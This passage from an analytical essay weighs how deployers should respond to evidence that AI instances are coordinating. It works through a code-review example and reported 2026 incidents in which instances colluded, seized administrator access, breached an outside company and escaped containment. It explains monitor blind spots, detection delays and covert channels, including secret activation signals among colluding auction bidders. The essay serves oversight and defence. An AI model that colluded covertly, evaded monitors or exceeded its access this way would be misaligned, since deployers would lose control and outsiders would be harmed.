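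The attack did subside after many runs ended on 12 July. Instances often run only briefly, which limits what any one of them can do, but their messages and the effects of training can outlast them. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three successive groups of coordinating instances at OpenAI over three months, each emerging after the previous one had been wiped out. Patel's term "civilizations" is dramatic, but the sequence is evidence against the idea that the problem corrects itself.

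This is a single company's experience, and it became public because the coordination grew so large. Attempts that failed early would attract much less attention. On 8 July, instances set up another board about five hours before the main one, and it was used far less. But most of its potential users seem to have gone to the more popular board, so its failure did not protect anyone.

Easterbrook's argument may work better where instances set prices for competing businesses. If their prices rise together, customers can buy elsewhere and new sellers can enter the market. The code-review company has no such protection. Its customers will report some of the faults that copying lets through, but only after those faults have reached them.

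Baker warns that dominant firms can protect themselves, and notes that Microsoft kept its power in operating systems by excluding technologies that might have weakened it. Similarly, OpenAI's instances gained administrator control of the store they used to communicate. Coordination that gives instances more control can become harder to stop the longer it lasts, so a deployer should not assume that the harm will stay the same from week to week.

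### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harm continues after coordination ends. Leaked customer data cannot be made private again, so *H* has to include all later losses that this week's coordination might cause.

Suppose coordinating reviewers have a 1% chance each week of leaking data, and a leak would cost $100 million. This raises the expected harm by $1 million, to $3 million. Separation may be less effective against a leak than against copied verdicts, because a single instance can leak data without help. Suppose it averts 30% of the leak risk, while a pause averts 95%. Separation is then better than continuing when the probability of coordination is above about 1.2%, only slightly lower than before. But the threshold for pausing instead of separating falls from 16% to 7%.

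At a probability of 4.3%, separation still has the lowest expected cost. A company that would go bankrupt after a leak might reasonably pause anyway. Expected cost treats a certain loss of $1 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 million, but a small company can survive only the smaller loss. Such a company could instead set a limit on the risk of disaster and choose the cheapest response that stays below it.

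| Response at *p* = 4.3% | Expected cost, thousands of dollars a week | Chance of a leak this week |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 129 | 4.3 in 10,000 |
| Separate | 76 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| Pause | 106 | 0.2 in 10,000 |

With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to pause, at an extra expected cost of $30,000 a week. The ceiling is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and if it were too low, the company couldn't run reviewers at all.

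*Removable Defects* similarly argues that detection remains practical as disasters that a system cannot survive become more severe. If a disaster becomes ten times as severe, a detector has to miss a tenth as many. But according to the paper, the resources needed for detection grow only with the logarithm of the severity, so each tenfold increase requires about the same additional amount.

This is encouraging where each observation provides new evidence, but repeated alarms or more weeks of monitoring with the same miss rate may add almost nothing to what a deployer already knows about coordination. A deployer facing severe harm therefore cannot rely on detection alone and also has to limit what the instances could damage.

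Stopping instances can also do irreversible harm. A week's pause in code review might delay a fix for a security flaw that criminals are already using. The harm from that delay belongs in *c*, and it could make a seemingly cautious pause more dangerous than letting the instances continue. The company could avoid much of this harm by having people review urgent fixes during the pause.

### Harm to people who did not choose the risk

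A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to act. Suppose it would bear a quarter of the $2 million in harm, and its customers and strangers would bear the rest. For the company, *H* is then $500,000, so separation is worth its cost only if the probability of coordination is above 5.7%, and a pause is better than separation only above 64%. If an alarm put the probability at 4.3%, the company would continue, and at 31% it would separate. If it counted everyone's losses, it should separate at 4.3% and pause at 31%.

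In July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI restarted its tests and no warning that it might need to defend itself. The same could happen to others. After the attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would not swarm and escape their testing environments.

At the least, a deployer should count outsiders' losses in full. Lawsuits and fines may push it to do so, but only if victims can find out who harmed them. For a week after the attack began, even OpenAI did not know who was responsible.

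Counting harms to outsiders in full may still not be enough. A company gains from running its instances, but a stranger may bear the risk and get nothing. Many people think it is wrong to impose a serious risk on someone without consent, even when the benefits to others are larger. A deployer who agrees could set a separate limit on the risk to outsiders, as in the leak example, and not let its own profits justify exceeding it.

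Excessive caution can also harm outsiders. Users may depend on the software the reviewers check, and they did not choose a pause either. Their losses count, but it is usually easier to compensate people for a delayed update than for stolen data.

### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Every cost in the code-review example is invented, and a real company would also have to guess at some of them. A threshold as precise as 1.4% can make those guesses look like measurements. A manager who has already decided to keep the instances running can also use the calculation to hide that decision, simply by choosing a low figure for *H*. Baker made a similar complaint about antitrust, where he said a neutral method had been producing lenient answers because its users chose lenient assumptions.

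Easterbrook had little faith in detailed calculations. He doubted that twelve economists with all the available data and an unlimited computer budget would agree on whether a business practice was good for consumers, so he wanted courts to use simple presumptions instead of weighing everything in each case.

Suppose the company can say only that separation costs between $10,000 and $40,000 a week and averts between 50% and 90% of the harm, and that the harm is between $500,000 and $8 million. The threshold for separation could then be as low as 0.14% or as high as 16%. If the probability of coordination after an alarm is 31%, separation is justified anywhere in that range. If it is 4.3%, the answer depends on which guesses are right.

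A company that lets its instances run has made a choice, even if it refuses to use numbers, and it can calculate what that choice assumes. If separation costs $20,000 and averts 70% of the harm, and the probability of coordination is 4.3%, letting the instances run makes sense only if coordination would do less than about $660,000 of harm a week. Engineers and security staff may not be able to estimate the harm precisely, but they can often say whether it would exceed that figure.

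A company can't reliably estimate the worst harms from its own experience. *Removable Defects* points out that a well-run system stops producing the disasters a detector could learn from, so examples have to come from history, simulations or other systems' failures. Estimates of *H* have to draw on the same sources, because a company that has never had a serious incident may face low risks, have good safeguards or have been lucky.

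The company can make the numbers harder to manipulate by agreeing on them before an alarm and having someone outside the project estimate the harm. It could then turn them into simple presumptions of the kind Easterbrook favoured, such as separating the instances after any credible alarm and pausing them if they can reach customers' data. Responders would not have to make these estimates during an alarm, but the company would need to revisit the rules whenever it gave the instances new powers.

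## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

After its reviewers' joint misses doubled, the code-review company put the chance of copying at 25%. Copying would cause about $500,000 of harm a week, so the company calculated that separating the reviewers was the better choice. Staff may still want more evidence before doing so. Whether they should wait depends on the *value of information*, which is how much the expected cost falls if the company can choose its response after seeing the evidence instead of before.

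Evidence has no value if every possible result would lead to the same choice. At these stakes, separation is the best response for any probability of copying between 5.7% and 64%. A finding could move the company's estimate out of that range only if it were at least 5.3 times as likely with copying as without it, or at least 5.5 times as likely without copying as with it. Another week of planted faults can't provide such a finding, because the expected joint miss rate is 6% whether the cause is copying or the model update. Waiting for those results would be pointless even if the reviewers did no harm in the meantime.

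Reading the shared notes is more promising. Suppose staff need a day to compare the notes with the access logs. If reviewers are copying, staff have a 90% chance of finding signs of it, and if they aren't, there is a 5% chance of a false positive. A positive result would raise the probability of copying to 86%, high enough to justify a pause, while a negative one would lower it to 3.4%, low enough to leave the reviewers alone. The expected cost if staff read the notes first is about $44,000 a week, compared with $57,500 for separating the reviewers without reading anything. The evidence is worth about $13,000 for each week that the decision stands, minus staff pay for gathering it.

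Leaving the reviewers connected for that day costs $9,600 more, on average, than separating them immediately. Waiting is still worthwhile if the resulting decision will stay in effect for more than about five days.

### Separating first and investigating afterwards

The company can act and investigate at the same time by copying the notes, disconnecting the store, and reading the copies while the reviewers work separately.

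| Plan | Expected cost over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Leave the reviewers connected throughout | $500,000 |
| Separate them throughout, without investigating | $230,000 |
| Leave them connected for a day, read the notes, then choose | $189,000 |
| Separate them for a day, read the notes, then choose | $179,000 |

Most of the saving comes from reading the notes. But if reading them took a week instead of a day, separating the reviewers first would save $67,500.

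The advantage of separating the instances first shrinks if doing so is expensive to start or undo. If disconnecting and reconnecting the store cost $20,000 in staff time, separating first would be worthwhile only if the investigation took more than about two days. Leaving the instances unchanged while waiting also makes sense when coordination is too unlikely to justify even the mildest response, or when separating them would stop the behaviour that staff need to observe.

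Separating the reviewers also gives staff time to check the suspicion before they spend $600,000 on a redesign.

Some AI products already use short, reversible pauses. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running sessions that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A needless pause then wastes little more than the time the user takes to review the alert.

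### Adding up evidence as it arrives

A company that decides to wait also needs to know when to stop waiting. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that updates the evidence after every observation and ends as soon as it is strong enough. To test whether the joint miss rate is 6% or still 3%, the company would do the following:

1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. Multiply it by 2 (0.06/0.03) whenever both reviewers miss a planted fault.
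3. Multiply it by about 0.97 (0.94/0.97) whenever at least one of them catches it.
4. Stop and conclude that the rate is 6% if the ratio reaches an upper limit, or that it is 3% if the ratio falls to a lower limit.

One joint miss doubles the ratio, and about 22 faults without a joint miss halve it again.

The limits depend on how often the company is willing to be wrong. If *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and *β* the acceptable chance of missing a real rise, Wald's limits are approximately:

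- upper limit: (1 − *β*)/*α*
- lower limit: *β*/(1 − *α*)

With *α* at 1% and *β* at 5%, the company stops when the ratio reaches 95 or falls to about 0.05. On average, this takes about 350 planted faults if the rate has risen and 300 if it hasn't. A test that fixed the number of faults in advance would need more than 700 for the same error rates. Unlike with an ordinary significance test, staff can also check the result after every fault without making errors more likely.

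A monitor that judges each event separately loses this benefit. *OpenAI stoppt erneut* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the unauthorised internet access of 20 September, reports that OpenAI's monitoring treated some failed attempts to get past a restriction as harmless. Cornelißen argues that an agent that fails ten times against a barrier is testing it. If each failure were twice as probable from an instance testing the barrier as from an innocent one, ten independent failures would give a likelihood ratio of 1,024. But ten failures from one faulty script that keeps retrying are not independent, and might provide little more evidence than a single failure.

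### Detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that the joint miss rate has been either 3% or 6% from the start. A company that monitors its instances for months needs to detect a rise that could begin at any time, and a long normal period would make this test very slow to detect it. After 1,000 faults at the normal 3%, the ratio would typically be about 1 in 16,000. If the rate then rose to 6%, it would take about 800 more faults to bring the ratio back to 1.

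In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page solved this problem with a method now called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves, and never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln *LR*ₙ)

Here *S*ₙ is the total after *n* observations and *LR*ₙ is the likelihood ratio of the latest one. For the reviewers, each joint miss adds 0.693 and every other planted fault subtracts 0.031. While the joint-miss rate is 3%, the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to 6%, the total tends to climb until it crosses a threshold and sets off an alarm.

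A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. A standard approximation for the delay is:

delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the average amount each observation adds to the sum of logarithms after the change. For the reviewers, this is 0.06 × 0.693 − 0.94 × 0.0314, or about 0.0121. If the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 planted faults, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.0121, or about 760 faults.

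This figure overstates the delay. The approximation works best when false alarms are extremely rare, and a threshold based on it would give far fewer false alarms than the company asked for. If the company lowered the threshold until false alarms actually occurred about once per 10,000 faults, the average delay would be about 300, based on a more exact formula.

| Planted faults a day | Delay of 760 faults | Delay of 300 faults | Average time between false alarms |
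|---|---|---|---|
| 143 (the current 1,000 a week) | 5.3 days | 2.1 days | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 18 hours | 7 hours | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 1.8 hours | 43 minutes | 1 day |

Planting more faults gives faster detection but also more false alarms a week, unless the company raises the threshold. By the first approximation, raising it enough to make false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 190 faults to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. The fleet's capacity is a harder limit. It checks 2,000 changes a day, so planting 1,000 faults a day would take up as much as half its capacity, and planting 10,000 would be impossible.

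CUSUM doesn't show why the rate rose, though. Planted faults provide no information about whether copying or the update caused the rise, so staff could wait indefinitely without finding out.

### How quickly instances can act

In July 2026, OpenAI's instances obtained confidential data from Hugging Face about two and a half days after their new message board appeared. An alarm with a delay of 5.3 days would have come almost three days too late. An average delay of 2.1 days would have left about ten hours before the instances obtained the data, but individual delays vary, so many alarms would still have been late.

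Harm can also accelerate while staff wait. OpenAI reports that its instances went from running code in a single component at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The earlier calculation assumed that each day of waiting adds the same amount of harm, so it would have badly understated the harm from waiting through those 13 hours.

A company that needs an answer within hours has to find more informative signs. The best version of Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe catches 45% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. If scans with this probe were independent, each would provide about 115 times as much information as a planted fault, and seven scans would provide as much as 760 faults. Repeated scans of the same pair are not independent, so the real advantage would be much smaller.

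Mohsin and Rahman also built a monitor that updates its assessment after each round of a conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 93% of collusion attempts in the round when the instruction to collude arrived, but it mostly detected which AI instances had received the instruction. Its guaranteed limit on false alarms also stopped holding when the researchers changed the wording of the prompts.

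Another option is a tripwire, such as a fake password that no instance has a legitimate reason to use. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. Setting off a well-designed tripwire even once could justify an immediate response, although an instance acting alone might set it off too.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Responders often have to decide before they can collect much new data. OpenAI introduced a rule for this situation in August 2026. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the relevant activity if they receive an urgent page and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. In that time, the code-review company would see only about three more planted faults.

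The rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI also has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. If the notification and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes, an instance could run for an hour, plus the time it takes for monitoring to notice the problem and for staff to pause the instance. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run "stops" if staff can't clear the flag in time, but OpenAI describes this as an expectation, which people still have to carry out.

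#### Who has to prove what

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued. Under the new rule, an activity must pause unless responders can show that the alarm is false, and unanswered questions count in favor of pausing.

The new rule may also change what responders have to prove. The port sweep that set off the June alert was real, and so was the communication they found. If "false positive" has its ordinary meaning, they could not have dismissed the alert as one, even if they believed the behaviour was a harmless part of a hacking test. The rule would have required a pause if the alert was severe enough. But if the term also covers real behaviour that staff consider harmless, they could make the same mistake again. OpenAI could prevent this by defining the term to exclude such behaviour.

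It is reasonable to demand conclusive proof that nothing is wrong before letting a training run continue when a pause costs much less than the harm it might prevent. Suppose a pause costs $50,000, while a real escape would cause $50 million of harm, 95% of which the pause would avert. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of a real escape is above about 0.1%, so responders would have to be about 99.9% sure that nothing was wrong. If the possible harm were only $500,000, the threshold would be about 11%, and demanding conclusive proof would cause many pauses that weren't worth their cost, which is a good reason to limit the rule to severe alerts.

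At the 30-minute limit, staff pause the activity and continue investigating, much as the code-review company would separate its reviewers before reading their notes. A training run can usually resume from a saved version, so a short pause is easier to reverse than harm to outsiders.

#### How many false alarms would make the rule unworkable?

Suppose responders fail to clear 20% of false alarms within 30 minutes, and each of those leads to a four-hour pause. If a company is willing to lose 5% of a training run's time to these needless pauses, they can take up an average of 1.2 hours a day. That allows 0.3 pauses, or 1.5 false alarms, a day.

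This limit is very demanding for a monitor that reads a lot of text. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding agents' work. If a training run produced 300,000 such records a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. To stay within the limit of 1.5, the monitor could wrongly flag only 1 in 200,000 harmless records.

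According to The Next Web, OpenAI's classifiers pass suspicious activity to an automated investigator, which can then page the human teams. If the classifiers had a 1% false-alarm rate in this example, the investigator would have to dismiss all but 1 in 2,000 of their false flags. It would also have to avoid dismissing real incidents, because the rule would never apply to any it dismissed.

Staff time could run out first in a company with many runs. If one team spends 30 minutes on each alert and ten arrive at random times each day, about one in five will arrive while the team is busy with another. Responders would then have less than half an hour to investigate the new alert, so they would be more likely to pause harmless work just because they had run out of time. The company could hire a second team, or accept the extra pauses if they disrupt little work.

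OpenAI has not published how often its system pages people needlessly or how long the resulting pauses last, so outsiders can't calculate whether its rule is sustainable.

#### What happened in September

The best-documented alert since August concerned the unauthorised internet access of 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand.

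The delay was five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The published accounts don't make clear whether this alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, so the delay doesn't prove that staff broke it. But staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and such a rule should prevent that confusion. Detection took at most 15 of the 168 minutes described, so faster monitoring would have made little difference. A working automatic stop could have ended the run more than two hours earlier.

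The monitoring was less successful than the 15-minute alert suggests. Cornelißen reports that a later review found other unauthorised accesses that the system had rated as less serious than they were. A detector for unusual network traffic also excluded the affected environment, although the system had recorded the traffic. A rule about severe alerts can't help if the monitor rates an incident too low or doesn't cover it. Because the alert was correct, the incident also doesn't show how well the rule works when an alert is false.

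### Would the new monitoring have caught the July attack?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, which began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. On that estimate, the page would have come at least five hours before an instance posted working Hugging Face logins to the message board. Even with a delay as long as the one in September, staff would have had almost a day to prevent the breach.

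No outside group has published a check of this estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors did not run on the tests involved in the incident, so the estimate comes from a reconstruction. If the current system includes improvements OpenAI made with hindsight, it may also do worse on a new incident than on this one.

The September alert is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. The monitoring flagged a new incident within 15 minutes, while the July estimate requires only an alert within about a day and a half of the new board's appearance. But the monitoring also rated some accesses too low, so it can underrate the importance of activity it detects.

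Outsiders could test the estimate by running a version of the monitor from before the incident on the saved July transcripts. They would also need to run the current system on similar tests in which nothing went wrong and count the false alarms. A system that paged staff about every hacking test in July would have caught the attack, but responders might have given that alert no more attention than they gave the one on 27 June.

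Even if the estimate is right about July, it may not apply to newer models. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitoring written reasoning is substantially less effective for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The July instances often wrote openly about what they were doing, which would have made them unusually easy to catch.

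## How can separating the instances test whether they were coordinating?

The code-review company can find out why its reviewers' joint misses doubled by taking the shared notes away from some reviewers. Joint misses should fall in that group if copying caused the rise, and stay the same if the model update did. An experiment like this is a *separation test*.

### Why intervening tells more than watching

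Social scientists face a similar problem when friends behave alike. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, and ask why Ian would jump off a bridge if Joey did. Joey's example might inspire him. But they might have become friends because they both enjoy danger, or the bridge might be collapsing under them. Restraining Joey makes Ian less likely to jump only if Joey influences him.

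Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone generally can't separate influence from shared traits that nobody has measured. Because friends tend to be alike, an observer can learn something about Ian's character from his friend Joey's past behaviour. This helps predict what Ian will do next, even if Joey has no influence on him. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour does not solve the problem. One study they discuss matched people on 46 characteristics, but this could not rule out the effect of a characteristic missing from the data.

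Asymmetry in how well two parties predict each other doesn't prove influence either. Suppose Ian considers Joey a friend, but Joey doesn't consider Ian one, and Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. This may suggest that Joey influences Ian, but Shalizi and Thomas found this kind of asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. So the code-review company should be careful about inferring copying just because one reviewer's verdicts tend to match those its partner gave earlier.

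*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two common sources of confusion: similar people form ties, and people with ties share surroundings. Copies of a model are an extreme case of both, since they have the same weights and receive the same updates. But a deployer can decide which copies are connected to each other, while researchers studying friendships usually can't control who is connected.

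*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents with and without communication on five sets of questions. It estimated that two agents from different model families had an error correlation of about 0.35 even when they answered independently. Passing answers along a chain of agents added about 0.18, and a debate added about 0.12. Someone who saw only the chain's total of 0.53 might have attributed all of it to communication, although about two thirds of it was present when the agents answered independently.

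Average accuracy would have hidden much of the effect. On the TruthfulQA question set, 32% of the agents that were right on their own became wrong in the chain, while 9% of those that were wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 percentage points because many more agents had started out wrong. The code-review company also needs to measure joint misses, since its reviewers' individual miss rate never changed.

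### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the joint miss rate if the company takes the notes away from half of the pairs. It assumes that each explanation accounts for the entire rise from 3% to 6%.

| Explanation | Pairs without notes | Pairs with notes | After the company restores the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Falls to 3% | Falls to 3% | Stays at 3% |
| Common cause, such as the update | Stays at 6% | Stays at 6% | Stays at 6% |
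| Authorised teamwork through the notes | Falls to 3% | Stays at 6% | Returns to 6% |
| Unauthorised coordination through the notes | Falls to 3% | Stays at 6% | Returns to 6% |
| Coordination without messages | Stays at 6% | Stays at 6% | Stays at 6% |

A sharp fall in coordination after the instances are separated shows that the channel between them mattered, but not whether they were allowed to use it. Authorised teamwork depends on the channel too. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), researchers removed communication, written memory and reasoning one at a time from teams that were supposed to cooperate, and removing communication reduced coordination the most for both models they tested. Staff therefore have to check the instructions to find out whether the coordination was authorised.

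The test also doesn't distinguish a common cause from coordination that happens without messages. The pricing agents in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), for example, can reach high prices using only the history of prices and sales. Those prices are a channel, but a company could cut it off only by hiding or altering the price history that each agent sees, which would change the market itself.

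Reviewers that independently settle on the same obvious answer don't have even this kind of channel, so the company could detect their coordination only by changing what it rewards. Ballestero and colleagues did this by rewarding models first for matching and then for differing.

### Designing the test

A careful test would go like this:

1. Write down what each explanation predicts, how many planted faults the test will use, and what the company will do after each result. Include something that should stay the same, such as the individual miss rate of 10%. If that changes too, separation has affected more than copying.
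2. List every known channel between the reviewers, including the notes, comments on the code, caches and shared logins. Cut all those that could carry a verdict.
3. Draw lots to decide which pairs to separate. If staff pick the pairs with the most joint misses, some will improve simply because they had been unlucky before.
4. Keep the model, prompt and mix of tasks the same in both groups, and postpone any further updates.
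5. Copy the notes and logs before changing anything. During the test, check that the separated reviewers really can't open the store.
6. When the test is over, restore the notes to some of the separated pairs and see whether joint misses rise again. The company can limit the risk by doing this only on old changes with planted faults.

Deciding in advance what to measure matters because different measures can give different answers. Nakamura and colleagues tested the reverse of separation by adding a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without suggesting that they collude. They compared the results with runs that had no private channel, using ten matched starting points for each of 19 models. On a scale from 0 to 5, the agents' messages became 0.51 points more collusive on average. But the pair's advantage over the other agents did not rise detectably (estimated increase 0.31,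 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19).

The researchers then ran more tests on one model that had shown a large advantage. Across 50 starting points, its advantage averaged 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They describe this result as exploratory because they chose the model after seeing its earlier score. The code-review company would face the same problem if, after the test, it picked out the pairs where separation seemed to work best.

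### Randomised, staggered or before-and-after?

The company could separate a random half of the pairs, separate everyone in stages, or separate everyone at once.

| Design | What the company compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | Separated and connected pairs over the same days | Half of the pairs stay connected during the test |
| Staggered | Pairs separated early with pairs still waiting | Some pairs stay connected, and the analysis is harder |
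| Before-and-after | The whole fleet before and after separation | Anything else that changes at the same time can distort the result |

Medical researchers call the staggered version a stepped wedge trial. In *The stepped wedge trial design*, Brown and Lilford (2006) explain that every group eventually receives the treatment, but in random order. They consider the design especially suitable when researchers expect a treatment to do more good than harm, or can't deliver it to everyone at once. The code-review company might use it if its engineers could replace only 25 pairs' logins at a time.

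Staggering doesn't necessarily protect more reviewers during the test, though. Suppose the company separates 100 pairs in four groups of 25, the first immediately and the others after 3.5, 7 and 10.5 days. On average, half of the pairs are still connected during those 10.5 days, as in the randomised design. If the company compares only pairs working on the same days, it also needs about 20% more planted faults for equally precise results, because the numbers of connected and separated pairs are usually unequal.

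Comparing each pair with its own earlier performance can recover some of this precision. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* warns that researchers must then account for changes over time, and that effects can carry over from one stage to the next. For example, a reviewer that still has a partner's notes in its context may keep using them after losing access to the store.

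The before-and-after design is the fastest and protects everyone. The company already has a week of results with the notes, and the whole fleet can review 750 planted faults in a little over five days. But the company's original problem arose because two things changed in the same week. If it separated all the instances just as customers began submitting simpler code, it could confuse the effects of two changes again. Restoring the notes later would help, because an unrelated change is unlikely to reverse at the same time.

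### Working through the reviewers' test

To choose the size of a randomised test, the company has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. At 5% significance, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference when separation has no effect. At 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 3%. A standard approximation for the number of planted faults in each group is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

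The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With *p*₁ at 6% and *p*₂ at 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0855/0.0009, or about 750 faults per group. At 1,000 planted faults a week, split equally between the groups, the test takes ten and a half days.

Suppose the separated pairs jointly miss 24 of their 750 faults, or 3.2%, while the connected pairs miss 45, or 6%. A difference this large would occur about 1% of the time if separation had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, so the company can be fairly confident that removing the notes helped, but much less sure of the size of the effect.

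The likelihood ratio compares how probable the 24 joint misses are if copying caused the rise, which predicts 3%, and if the update did, which predicts 6%:

(0.03/0.06)²⁴ × (0.97/0.94)⁷²⁶ ≈ 480

By Bayes' rule, this raises the probability of coordination from 4.3% to about 96%. The table shows how quickly that probability changes with the number of joint misses.

| Joint misses in 750 separated reviews | Likelihood ratio for copying | Probability if it was 4.3% before | Probability if it was 25% before |
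|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 480 | 96% | 99% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 22% | 67% |
| 36 | 0.08 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 45 | 0.0001 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

#### What the 480 assumes

The figure of 480 assumes that the connected pairs stay near 6% and that separation stops the copying completely without otherwise affecting joint misses. If the connected pairs also fell to 3%, chance or some other change would explain the result better than copying.

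The ratio compares only two explanations: either copying caused the whole rise or the update did. If each caused half of it, the separated pairs would miss about 4.5%, or 34 faults. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.34, which counts against copying even though reviewers would be copying verdicts in about 27% of reviews. The company should therefore also estimate the size of the fall, not just choose the explanation that fits better.

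Treating all 750 faults as independent may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If 43 of the 100 pairs copied every verdict and the others never did, results from the same pair would tend to be alike, and the company would need about 930 faults per group. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* found that researchers often overlook this issue. Of the 85 study reports in the review, 71 gave sample size calculations, but only 59 allowed for similarity within groups.

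The company could reduce the number of faults it needs by planting the *same* faults in both groups. Faults that no copy of the model can detect would then affect both groups equally. If the model's blind spots are similar to those of past months, about 360 faults per group would be enough, and the test would take about five days.

### Replacing a message instead of removing it

Separated reviewers lose ordinary information about the code as well as the verdicts, and they work more slowly. If joint misses fall, the company may not know which of these changes caused the drop.

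Zhang and Emu (2026) show in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that removing a message can barely change a model's accuracy even when the model is using it. They studied models that pass each other internal numbers instead of text, and compared answers with the real message, with no message, and with a message about a different problem. On school mathematics problems, a small model did only 1 percentage point worse with the real message than with none. But a message about the wrong problem reduced accuracy by 6.2 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the right one raised accuracy by 5.2 points. Removing the real message made little difference because its benefit and harm nearly cancelled out.

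A test that only cuts the channel can also overstate how much the content of the messages contributed. On competition mathematics, the same model did 15 points better with messages, but 8.3 points of this gain remained when the message was about another problem. These tests used just 100 and 60 problems, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

The code-review company could add a third group that keeps the notes with all verdicts removed. If joint misses fall as much in this group as in the group without notes, reviewers were probably copying verdicts. If joint misses fall only in the group without notes, something else in the notes may be causing them, such as a comment that wrongly describes a piece of code as safe.

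It could also plant a false verdict by having staff add a note for the reviewers saying that a change with a planted fault is fine. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers changed a fact held by the sender but not the receiver's input, then checked whether the receiver's answer changed to match. A reviewer working alone misses 10% of planted faults. If reviewers adopt a partner's verdict 43% of the time, those that see the false note should miss about 49%.

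About 20 faults per group would be enough to detect a difference that large. But the test would show only that reviewers follow verdicts they find in the notes. Staff would have to read the notes to show that reviewers also write verdicts there.

#### A test on secret bidding

Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, used matched replacements to study coordination in simulated auctions. Some bidders were told to keep bids low and could pass private messages directly as activations, which did not appear in the public conversation. The researchers designed the signal in advance to make the lowest bid more likely, and they told the receiver to look for strategic meaning in it. The experiment therefore tested a planned attack and does not show whether agents would invent such a code themselves.

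The researchers compared six conditions:

- The agents bid independently, with no instruction to collude and no private message.
- The private channel carries an ordinary message.
- The agents collude in public text.
- The private channel carries the secret signal.
- A matched ordinary message from the same partner replaces the secret signal.
- The agents have the instruction to collude, but the researchers block the private message.

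The last condition is especially useful because it removes the message while leaving the motive in place. If the low bids disappear when the researchers block or replace the message, the message was probably causing them. If the low bids continue, the instruction alone may be enough to cause them.

With the secret signal, colluding agents made many more low bids (bids within 5 credits of the starting price). The table compares these agents with independent bidders.

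| Model | Change in auction revenue, credits | Change in share of low bids, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −11.8 | +61.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | −11.1 | +62.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −12.4 | +56.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.6 | +16.7 |

Independent bidders had neither the signal nor the instruction, so these differences combine the effects of both. To measure how the private message affected a particular bid, Kaur and colleagues compared the agent's bidding probabilities with those from a matched run, preferably one where they had blocked the message. In auctions with 25 to 100 Qwen bidders, this comparison perfectly separated bids made with the secret signal from the others (AUROC 1.00). But the monitor needs a matched run available whenever it checks a bid, and most monitoring systems don't have one.

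They then tried to stop the collusion. *Recovery* in the table measures how far the receivers' bidding moved back towards what it was with ordinary messages.

| Intervention | Fall in share of low bids, percentage points | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tell colluders to act independently | 2.0 | 12% |
| Give every agent a general instruction about proper conduct | 29.5 | 3% |
| Use matched neutral runs for a quarter of colluders, instructions for the rest | 16.2 | 35% |
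| Use matched neutral runs for half | 28.3 | 70% |
| Use matched neutral runs for three quarters | 39.0 | 93% |
| Use matched neutral runs for all | 47.3 | 100% |

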